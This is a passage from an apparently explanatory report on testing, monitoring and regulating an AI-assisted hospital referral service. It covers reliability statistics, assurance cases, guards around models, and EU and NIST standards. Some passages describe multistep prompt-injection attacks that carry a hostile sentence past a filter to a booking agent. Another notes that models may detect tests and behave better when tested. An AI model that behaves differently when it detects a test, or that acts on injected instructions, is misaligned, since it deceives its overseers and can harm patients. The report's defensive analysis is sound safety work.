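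The test also requires someone to know the right clinic for every patient. At six minutes a booking, clerks would need 3,000 hours to check 30,000 bookings. If they missed one in five of the wrong bookings, the test would need 37,500 bookings to support the same claim.

Only cases in which the failure could happen count as trials. The letter reader is allowed to lose about one warning symptom in 9,000, but only 1,000 letters a day mention one. Collecting 30,000 such letters for a test would take a month.

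Finally, the result applies only to the version that was tested. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so the record from before the repair is weak evidence about the repaired program. People may also not notice that a change matters. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) recalls that the security company CrowdStrike had tested its program before July 2024, when it sent customers a faulty data file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. The hospital's prompts and its list of clinics are also data, and changing them can invalidate a test.

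### The case against relying on tests alone

Aviation requires far rarer failures than the hospital does. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

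Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer may infer from success. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. That record is very weak support for a claim about a billion hours.

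Finding and repairing faults does not remove the need for long testing, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and later repairs improve reliability less. In one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A developer's good record does not help much either. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, the same reasoning gives it a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) in the next, which is only 92% after ten successes.

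Most of the hospital's limits are loose enough to verify by testing. Showing that the system meets the limit of ten wrongly cancelled appointments a year, or 1 in 365,000 bookings, would take about 110 days of traffic without a failure. A limit of one in a billion would take more than 800 years to verify.

One reply to the argument is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that this can work for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimated testing time falls to 1.3 years. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheaper computers have made much longer simulations practical. But engineers then have to check whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the outputs is correct.

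Engineers can also combine tests with other reasons for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a case in which careful analysis has made engineers 95% confident that a program contains no faults. A failure-free test then supports a reliability claim for a period ten times as long as the test. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of tests would be enough to begin service, and the first year's record would help to justify the second year of flying.

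The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this step-by-step approach when it relies only on tests and experience, but accepts it when engineers have sound prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users bear more risk. The hospital's larger difficulty is that no one can read a trained model and become 95% confident that it has no faults, so the method could support the calendar software but not the hosted model.

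Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that no one can demonstrate. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s similarly barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. But Littlewood and Strigini reject any universal limit, because the evidence engineers can collect differs between systems. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that a numerical estimate is possible in at least one useful case, but doubts that one will be practical in all such cases.

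### Looking for rare failures on purpose

Random testing wastes most of its runs on easy cases. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% would take ten million runs. They tested three small models on school mathematics problems, with about 100,000 versions of each problem, and found that failures clustered. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

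Their method draws some versions at random, notes which names and numbers appear in the failures, and then draws those more often. To correct for the unequal sampling, it multiplies each failure by a weight:

weight = how often the case occurs in normal use / how often the testers chose it

Suppose the hospital tests the letter reader on 800 handwritten letters and 200 typed ones, but only a fifth of the letters it normally receives are handwritten. Each handwritten failure then counts as 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, and each typed failure as 0.8/0.2, or four. If the reader fails on 80 handwritten letters and two typed ones, the estimated failure rate is (80 × 0.25 + 2 × 4) / 1,000, or 2.8%, the same as its rate in normal traffic.

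In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling, though in another case the reduction was less than fourfold. It also showed that one model failed 2.4 times as often as another on the same problem, although both were more than 99.9% accurate. But the researchers left out problems on which a model failed too rarely to give a reliable estimate. Mathematics problems also have known answers and a few numbers to vary, whereas doctors' letters differ in ways nobody has listed.

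| Kind of test | Example at the hospital | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Reword letters, blur scans and swap date formats | Error rates for each alteration, and the overall rate if staff know how common each one is | Errors on kinds of letter that nobody thought to include |
| Injected faults | Delay the calendar's replies or corrupt a record | How often the service copes with a given fault | How often that fault happens |
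| Expert attack | Pay skilled testers to try to take over the booking agent | Which attacks work, and how much effort they take | How often criminals will attack, or whether a better attack exists |

Staff can combine fault-injection results with service records. If one reply in 1,000 arrives malformed and the software catches 98% of those, about one referral in 50,000 goes ahead with a malformed reply. Pan and colleagues cite experiments of this kind in which an agent's reliability depended on the surrounding software as well as the model.

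A failed attack is harder to interpret, since real attackers adapt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks with several steps, such as getting a hostile sentence past the filter, into the record and then to the booking agent. Suppose testers try each of four steps ten times and never succeed. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of a complete success is then at most 1% for up to 169 attempts at single steps, provided that every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. If attackers keep their progress, the 1% limit holds for only ten attempts. The hospital should therefore cancel stolen credentials and delete suspicious records after a failed attack, so that the next one has to start from the beginning. The calculation also assumes that attackers do no better at any step than the testers did, which the test cannot confirm.

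Some models also judge, rightly or wrongly, whether a task is a test, as Claude models did in the incidents Anthropic assessed in 2026. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will underestimate its failures. The hospital's invented patients should therefore look like real ones, and staff should compare test results with checks on live bookings.

### Monitoring the service in use

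The simplest form of monitoring is to have clerks check a random sample. Suppose they compare 100 of the letter reader's records with the original letters every day, and normally find one error. The hospital has to decide how many errors in a day should raise an alarm. A low number produces false alarms, and a high one lets a real fault continue for longer:

| Errors that raise an alarm | False alarms a year | Average time to notice a rise from 1% to 2% | Extra wrong records by then |
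|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 3 days | 310 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 days | 710 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 days | 2,000 |
| 6 | 1 every 5 years | 65 days | 6,500 |

Pan and colleagues advise choosing a method according to the consequences of false alarms and late detection. If staff can rule out a false alarm in an hour, 29 a year are worth accepting to find a fault 17 days sooner. If each alarm stops the letter reader and sends all its work to nurses, a limit of four or five a year would make more sense. Any of the four rules would detect a rise to 6% within two days on average.

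A running total makes better use of the same checks. Each day, staff subtract 1.5 from the number of errors and add the result to the total, resetting it to zero if it becomes negative. Three days with three, three and two errors would raise the total from zero to 3.5, although none of those days would break a four-error limit. The hospital still has to choose the total that triggers an alarm, with the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

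Sampling is too slow to detect lost warning symptoms. The silent fault in the hospital's ranking loses 500 of the 1,000 warnings that arrive each day, and staff have to stop it within 43 minutes. Test letters with known warnings can reveal the fault in time. If software sends ten of them to the reader every 20 minutes, the first batch after the fault begins has a 99.9% chance of exposing it. A milder fault that lost 5% of warnings would take about 40 minutes to detect on average, and one or two patients' warnings would be lost in that time. At five cents a letter, the tests cost $36 a day. If the reader normally loses one warning in 10,000, they produce a false alarm about every two weeks.

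Staff should replace the test letters regularly and keep them out of the real calendar. Even then, testing can reveal only faults that affect similar letters.

Drift detection checks for changes in the service's inputs or outputs, without needing correct answers to compare them with. In an average hour, about 42 of the 417 records should contain a warning, normally give or take six. If the number falls to 21, something has probably gone wrong. But a real change, such as a flu outbreak, can also shift the number. Drift detection may also miss a fault that swaps one symptom for another, because the number of warnings may stay the same.

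Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking lesser failures as early warnings. Engineers might count how often a self-driving car passes within a metre of a pedestrian. The hospital could count how often the calendar refuses a request from the booking agent. Blocking a bad request harms no patient, but a rise from two to 20 refusals per 1,000 bookings suggests that the agent has changed.

### An assurance case for the booking agent

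An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Pan and colleagues recommend writing one before giving a system more independence. The following short case for the booking agent uses invented results:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The booking agent sends fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients to the wrong clinic and cannot cancel appointments |
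| Envelope | Referrals from the network's family doctors, at up to 1,250 an hour, to the clinics on the present list; the present model, prompt, gateway and letter reader |
| Evidence on clinics | Staff ran the agent on 195,000 referrals drawn at random from the past year and compared its choices with the clinics that finally treated the patients. Clerks examined every disagreement and found nine errors by the agent |
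| Evidence on cancellations | A test program took the agent's place and sent 10,000 forbidden requests. The calendar refused them all, and engineers reviewed its permission rules |
| Evidence from service | Clerks check 100 live bookings a day |
| Strongest objection | If a patient was treated at the wrong clinic last year and the agent chose the same one, the test counted an error as a success |
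| Reply to the objection | Clerks rechecked 3,000 bookings on which the agent and the old record agreed, and found no errors |
| What voids the evidence on clinics | A new model, prompt, gateway, letter reader or list of clinics; two wrong clinics among a month's 3,000 checked bookings |
| What voids the evidence on cancellations | Any change to the calendar software or the agent's permissions |

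The evidence is insufficient because too few bookings were rechecked. Nine errors in 195,000 bookings support an error rate below about 1 in 12,000 with 95% confidence, but by the rule of three, the 3,000 rechecked bookings support only a shared-error rate below 1 in 1,000. Together, the two results support a claim of about 1 in 900, or up to 11 patients a day.

The managers should therefore reject this case in its current form. They could pay clerks to recheck another 50,000 bookings, which would take 5,000 hours and might still reveal errors. Or they could accept the weaker claim and have every clinic review new bookings on the day they arrive, so that a patient sent to the wrong place loses only a day.

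### Trusting the model or guarding it

The case for the booking agent relies on two kinds of argument. The hospital has to trust the model to choose the right clinic, but it does not have to trust the model to prevent cancellations, because the calendar blocks them. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "trustworthiness perspective" for seeking assurance in the model itself, through careful training, built-in safeguards and tests. They propose the "dependability perspective" instead, in which engineers surround the model with simpler programs, or guards.

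They favour guards, but accept that most systems need some of both. A guard works best when it does not need AI to get its information. For example, an ordinary navigation system can tell whether a drone has left its permitted airspace and turn it back, whatever the AI pilot does. A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard has to recognise what is on the road. In March 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other objects, so it never predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications could have made the same mistake.

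The hospital's calendar is more like the drone's navigation system, since it records which appointments exist and whom they belong to. A similar guard could stop the agent from booking a 60-year-old into a children's clinic, because the patient register contains the date of birth. No simple program can tell whether a vague description of chest pain belongs in cardiology or gastroenterology. A second model could check that choice, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no practical way to prove that the two models would fail independently.

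Guards also have drawbacks. A simple emergency brake may stop a car abruptly when better perception would have slowed it earlier, and a strict calendar may reject a sensible but unusual booking. The hospital should still prefer a guard wherever one can enforce the rule, because the evidence for the guard still holds when the model changes.

### Criticism of assurance cases

A persuasive document can make weak evidence seem stronger than it is. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people who combine different kinds of evidence, such as tests, good development practice and a supplier's record, usually do so informally and often unconvincingly. When they worked through such a combination mathematically, they found that it raised confidence only modestly. In their 2011 article, they add that there is little hard evidence that the practices recommended by safety standards make software more reliable.

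Some engineers object to putting numbers on design faults because they believe it encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it, and that probabilities at least allow people to argue about it. The booking agent's case supports their view, since people could easily have missed the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 900 in a purely verbal argument.

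Shaw's broader criticism of software assurance is that no one has compared its techniques systematically. The hospital therefore cannot look up whether 500 hours of attacks by experts would reveal more than 500 hours of checking old bookings. She proposes recording how credible each result is and where it came from, which would at least stop people from giving a supplier's promise the same weight as a measurement.

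The evidence may also support a different claim from the one people wanted. Shaw retells an example from Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer had to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers who wrote this requirement meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant the valve settings, and the software would have passed tests based on that reading. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add more catalyst, the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.

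The booking agent's case could contain a similar misunderstanding if the people who wrote it counted any clinic in the right specialty as correct, while doctors expected one the patient could reach. The people who built the agent are also poorly placed to look for such problems because they want the case to succeed. The hospital should ask doctors and patients to read the claim before testing begins, and have someone outside the project write the strongest objection they can.

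## Using standards and laws to give assurance

An insurer or a patient has little reason to trust an assurance case that only the hospital has judged. Conformity assessment is the procedure for judging whether a product or an organisation meets a law or standard. How much assurance the result gives depends on what the law or standard covers and who made the assessment.

### Who checks what

| Kind of text | Example | What a pass means | Who checks |
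|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act | A company may sell or use the product | The company itself or an approved outside body, then public authorities |
| Voluntary standard | ETSI EN 304 223 | The organisation follows agreed good practice | Nobody, unless a customer asks for proof |
| Harmonised standard | prEN 18282, if the EU adopts it | Authorities presume that the product meets the parts of the law that the standard covers | The same people who check the law |
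| Standard for a management process | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a working process for managing AI | A certification company, usually under the supervision of a national accreditation body |
| Product certificate | A European medical device certificate | One product design met set requirements | A notified body, which is an assessor that a government has approved |

A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company may ignore it, but then has to show in some other way that it meets the law. Until the citation appears, following the standard brings no legal benefit.

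Buyers can easily confuse the last two rows. A supplier with an excellent process for handling complaints can hold a management certificate and still sell a letter reader that misreads 3% of letters. A product certificate would give more evidence about the reader, but it would cover only the design the assessor examined.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's technical duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. They fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, but gives no numbers. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use, and paragraph 4 covers errors and faults. Paragraph 5, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems to be "resilient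 against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use".

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* puts medical devices in the later group.

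If the hospital is in the EU, its urgency classifier is the part of the service most likely to count as high-risk, because software that helps to decide on treatment is often a medical device. But European law exempts some devices from outside assessment if hospitals build them for their own patients, so a classifier the hospital built itself might not count as high-risk. The booking agent is harder to classify because it improves efficiency but can also delay care for an urgent patient. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for efficiency or convenience is not a safety component of a product, but AI whose failure would endanger health is. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss.

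The Act also affects the hospital's suppliers. Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a model or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give the system's provider. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models, so the hospital could use this rule with the hosted model's supplier but not with the gateway's maintainers. Article 55 requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, protect the models and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to keep a hospital's service running.

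The draft standard for paragraph 5 is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards bodies. It went out for comment on May 7, 2026, and is due to be published on January 12, 2027. It covers poisoned data, poisoned models, hostile inputs, theft of confidential information and flaws in models, and it defines indirect prompt injection. Clause 11.9 is headed "Acceptance criteria", which is promising for buyers who want measured results. But the draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so a company could follow it fully and still lose its publishing credentials, as LiteLLM did.

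### The Cyber Resilience Act and incident reports

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Annex I requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components. Manufacturers can assess compliance themselves for most products.

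The Act covers the referral service's calendar software if a company sells it, and the gateway if a company supplies it commercially. Non-profit foundations that support open-source software have lighter duties, and volunteers generally have none. The Act does not usually cover services that customers reach only over the internet, such as the hosted model. Medical devices have their own law.

If a product falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union now treats compliance with the latter as compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. This avoids a second cybersecurity assessment, but the provider must still show that the system is accurate and robust.

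An incident in the referral service could trigger reports under several laws:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours and details in 72; a final report 14 days after a fix for a flaw, or a month after the details for an incident |
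| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Hospital | An incident that causes severe disruption or considerable damage | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report a month later |
| Data protection law (GDPR), Article 33 | Hospital or insurer | A breach of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours |
| DORA, Article 19 | Insurer | A major computer incident | Four hours after classifying it as major and within 24 hours of noticing it, an update within 72 hours and a final report within a month |
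| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious harm, such as lasting injury | 15 days, or ten if someone has died |

If the classifier is a medical device, injuries must be reported under medical device law, which has similar deadlines. Some of the other rules may change, since White & Case reported in summer 2026 that amendments to NIS2 and the GDPR were still under negotiation.

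A malicious gateway release would qualify for a report because it introduces harmful code. The silent loss of warning symptoms might not qualify, because it involves no attack or outage and the AI Act's 15-day reporting period begins only when the provider establishes at least a reasonably likely link between the system and the harm.

The deadlines are also long compared with how quickly the fault causes harm. Suppose a second hospital of the same size has not noticed the same silent fault. If it learned of the fault only from a report filed after 15 days, it would already have lost 7,500 warnings. At one case of lasting harm for every 100 lost warnings, 75 patients would be harmed. Even a 24-hour warning would come after about five patients had been harmed. The reports mostly go to authorities, who may not pass them on. The two hospitals should therefore agree to warn each other directly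 as soon as either suspects a fault in the shared model.

### The voluntary texts

ETSI, another European standards body, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, on December 8, 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it. It is a European standard but not a harmonised one, and the Estonian national catalogue links it to no directive or regulation.

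ETSI (2025) divides duties among developers, system operators and data custodians. The hospital is a system operator for the booking agent and both a developer and a system operator for its own classifier. The standard requires ("shall") operators to keep an inventory that includes interdependencies (5.2.1-1) and to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3). It only recommends ("should") that operators watch for gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security (5.4.2-4) and that developers treat a major update as a new version that needs new tests (5.4.1-2). A hospital that cites the standard in a contract should therefore turn those two recommendations into requirements.

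NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is at an earlier stage, with a preliminary draft released on December 16, 2025. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). In November 2026, the project's page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

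NIST's control overlays will adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to different kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five planned uses, including single agents and teams of agents. So far NIST has published a concept paper and one annotated outline, which covers AI that makes predictions. That outline could help with the urgency classifier, but NIST hasn't yet published one that covers the booking agent. In the meantime, the hospital can use the existing catalogue, for example control AC-6 on least privilege.

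ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the only one of these voluntary texts that describes a whole management process. An organisation that follows it assesses AI risks (clause 6.1.2), plans how to monitor its systems (control A.6.2.6) and divides responsibilities with suppliers and customers (A.10.2). Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit every year.

### Evidence that would satisfy the provisions

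An assessor needs more than a policy that repeats the requirement. For the referral service, the evidence might be:

| Provision | Wording or duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 15(3) | Accuracy "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use" | Error rates for typed and handwritten letters, with the number tested and the model version |
| AI Act, 15(4) | "As resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Results of delaying replies, corrupting records and running at 1,250 letters an hour |
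| AI Act, 15(5) | Resistance to outsiders | Skilled testers' success rate for each type of attack, and the calendar's refusal of every forbidden request |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | No "known exploitable vulnerabilities" | A dated scan of the gateway's packages and an explanation of each flaw left open |
| EN 304 223, 5.1.2-6 | Permissions "only provided as required for functionality" | The booking agent's list of permissions, a reason for each, and tests of the limits |
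| EN 304 223, 5.2.3-3 | Operators "shall re-run evaluations on released models" | Results on the hospital's own letters for the version now in use |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.6 | A plan for operating and monitoring the system | Records of past alarms, how long staff took to respond and what they changed |

The hospital will already have most of this evidence if it has mapped, tested and monitored the service. Staff can keep it together in the assurance case instead of writing a separate file for each standard or law.

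### Which failures the texts cover

In the table below, "specific" means that the text describes the failure or requires a particular safeguard against it, and "general" means that a broad duty, such as managing risks, would cover it. The entries for prEN 18282 are based on the draft's scope, definitions and headings, which may change. The NIST column uses the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework outcomes that the draft profile builds on. The control overlays have no column because NIST has not drafted any.

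| Failure | AI Act | prEN 18282 (draft) | Cyber Resilience Act | EN 304 223 | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong output | Specific: 15(3) | None | None | General: 5.1.2-2 | None | General: A.6.2.4 |
| Silent degradation | General: 15(1), 72 | None | None | Specific, but only recommended: 5.4.2-4 | General: DE.CM-09 | General: A.6.2.6 |
| Prompt injection | Specific: 15(5) | Specific: 3.2.20, 10.6 | General: Annex I, Part I(1) | General: 5.1.2-2 | General: ID.RA-03 | General: 6.1.2 |
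| Agent with too much authority | General: 14 | General: 9 | General: Annex I, Part I(2)(d) | Specific: 5.1.2-6 | Specific: PR.AA-05 | General: A.9.2 |
| Poisoned training data | Specific: 15(5) | Specific: 10.1 | General: Annex I, Part I(1) | Specific: 5.2.4-2 | General: ID.RA-03 | General: A.7.5 |
| Tampered software release | General: 15(5) | None | Specific: 13(5); Annex I, Part II(7) | General: 5.2.3-1 | Specific: ID.RA-09 | General: A.10.3 |
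| Supplier's outage | General: 15(4) | None | General: Annex I, Part I(2)(h) | Specific: 5.2.2-5 | General: PR.IR-03 | General: 6.1.2 |
| Error that passes between organisations | General: 15(4) | None | General: Annex I, Part I(2)(i) | General: 5.2.1-1 | General: ID.AM-03 | General: A.10.2 |
| Many organisations that share one supplier | General: 55 | None | None | None | None | None |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Article 15(5) covers "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes a forged letter well, although it does not use the term "prompt injection". ETSI names indirect prompt injection in its introduction, but its provisions mention only "adversarial AI attacks" and unexpected inputs. NIST (2026) is working on more precise terms and published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defences against them on November 9, 2026, with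 comments due by December 18.

The texts are most detailed about attacks, where security experts have decades of practice to draw on. No binding requirement specifically covers silent degradation, which the hospital ranks first. Only general duties cover errors that pass between organisations, because each text addresses one organisation or one product at a time. The last row is almost empty, but finance has rules for that kind of dependence.

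### Shared suppliers in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 17, 2025. It deals with shared suppliers in several stages:

1. Each company keeps a register of its contracts for computer services (Article 28(3)). Before signing one for an important function, it considers whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier (Article 29).
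2. European supervisors combine the registers and look for suppliers whose failure would disrupt many companies and whom customers could not easily replace. They designate these as critical (Article 31).
3. A lead overseer can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes (Article 35). It can fine a supplier that withholds information, up to 1% of average daily turnover for each day.
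4. A supplier may reject a recommendation, but national authorities can then, as a last resort, make financial companies stop using it (Article 42).

The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, names 19 companies. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors renew the list every year.

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The regulators' rules, which took effect on January 1, 2025, require critical suppliers to map their dependencies, rehearse severe disruptions and report major incidents. The regulators can also give these suppliers binding directions. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers and urged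 it to consider AI and cloud companies.

These rules already affect the referral service because DORA covers the insurer. The insurer's register should name the supplier of the hosted model, which the hospital could not find out by itself. But the register goes to financial supervisors, and the hospital has no right to see it.

Health authorities could copy the registers first, since they cost less than inspections. If 200 hospitals each submitted a list of suppliers, an authority could sort the combined lists by supplier and find any model that most of the hospitals depend on. NIS2 already lets European bodies assess risks in a particular supply chain (Article 22), but it does not create a permanent overseer for each critical supplier.

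Copying the whole system would be harder. Registers list contracts, and free software often has none, so an open-source gateway could be missing from every register. If health, finance and energy each appointed an overseer, a model supplier might also receive conflicting recommendations. A single overseer that collects registers from every sector would avoid this, but it would need to know how a two-hour outage affects a hospital as well as a bank. Oversight also cannot create a second supplier. It is well suited to finding where many organisations depend on the same supplier and to making a supplier rehearse failures, but less suited to controlling the quality of a model's answers.

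### The case for standards, and the objections

A single hospital has little bargaining power with a large model supplier. If 200 hospitals ask the supplier to meet the same clause of a standard, it can prepare one answer for all of them, and it would lose more business by refusing. A standard also spares each buyer from working out the requirements alone. Laws can add duties that a supplier would not accept voluntarily, such as the written agreement under Article 25(4).

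A standard can set lasting rules and leave the list of current attacks to documents that are easier to revise, such as NIST's classification. Many of the rules in ETSI's EN 304 223 will stay useful. Least privilege, for example, will limit the damage from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Critics object that standards arrive too late, since attackers can change their methods within days, and some standards have been slow. The AI Act's high-risk rules slipped by 12 to 16 months, largely because of missing standards, and NIST had no draft overlay 15 months after its concept paper. But ETSI turned EN 304 223 from a technical specification into a European standard in eight months.

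A more damaging complaint is that organisations can produce the right documents without showing good results. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, turns part of the law into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer "yes" even if the system failed those tests badly. EN 304 223 similarly requires tests before deployment but sets no pass mark.

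No single pass mark would suit both film recommendations and advice about chest pain, so the buyer has to choose a number and write it into the contract. The accuracy declared under Article 15(3) helps, because the buyer can compare it with the service's actual results. It is not known whether certified organisations have fewer serious failures, and Shaw's complaint that nobody has compared assurance techniques systematically applies to certificates too.

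A certificate can also remain valid after the system has changed. If the supplier changed the hosted model every two months, it would make 18 changes during a three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, with only two yearly audits before renewal. That audit schedule is reasonable for a certificate about a process, since the auditor checks how the organisation handles changes in general. But it is misleading for a salesperson to present the certificate as proof that the current model works.

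The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43(4)), but the hospital may not know about a change to a model it rents. Under the transition rules, a system on the market before the high-risk duties start can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The European Union does not explain whether a new version of a rented model counts as a significant change, so owners have a reason to call a change minor. The hospital should ignore this legal question when it judges safety, because its evidence covers only the old version.

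Small firms pay more per customer for assessments. If an assessment costs €30,000, a gateway company with three customers has to recover €10,000 from each, while one with 300 customers needs only €100. Under the amended AI Act, smaller companies can use a simpler form for technical documents, which assessors have to accept, and can fit their quality management to their size. White & Case point out that many of the underlying requirements still apply. Customers can help by sharing the cost of one assessment and accepting the same results. They should not waive the tests, since an attack on a small gateway can reach as many patients as an attack on a large one.

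The most serious objection is that no one is responsible for the network as a whole. The provider is responsible for the classifier, the manufacturer for the calendar and the insurer for its payment decisions. Each can comply even if the connections between their systems fail. Supporters of the present approach reply that an organisation can hardly accept liability for software it does not control, and that contracts can fill the gaps. Contracts do work between two parties, but the hospital's contracts with the insurer and the model's supplier don't give anyone the right to test all five steps together. For that, the members would have to sign a joint agreement that appoints a coordinator, which no text in the table requires.

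### How a fully compliant service could fail

Suppose that in 2029 every organisation in the referral service complies with every text in the table, and holds the certificates to prove it.

1. The model's supplier releases an update that passes its own tests. In some letters, the model now writes the warning symptom in the box for the main complaint and leaves the warning box empty.
2. This happens with 5% of warnings, or 50 letters a day. Each month, the hospital follows its documented monitoring plan and checks 500 letters. It normally finds about 14 errors and now expects 16 or 17, so nobody notices a difference.
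3. The urgency classifier treats the 50 patients as routine. It works exactly as it did when the assessor approved it, and its own design has not changed.
4. The booking agent gives the patients routine appointments, within its permissions. The insurer's agent approves the payments.
5. Nobody files a report, because no attack or outage has occurred and nobody has linked an injury to the software.

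After 30 days the service has lost 1,500 warnings. At the rate assumed for the hospital's targets, about 15 patients have suffered lasting harm. The managers had allowed 100 lost warnings a year, and the fault broke that limit on its second day. But the hospital set the limit itself, so breaking it does not automatically break a law or a standard.

Compliance would still have prevented other failures. The booking agent could not have cancelled appointments, a scan might have found a known flaw in the gateway, and version records would let staff find the affected patients. To catch this fault, the hospital needs its own test letters and advance notice of the supplier's updates. It also needs the insurer and the other members to agree on who may stop the whole service, and to ensure that person can be reached by telephone at night.
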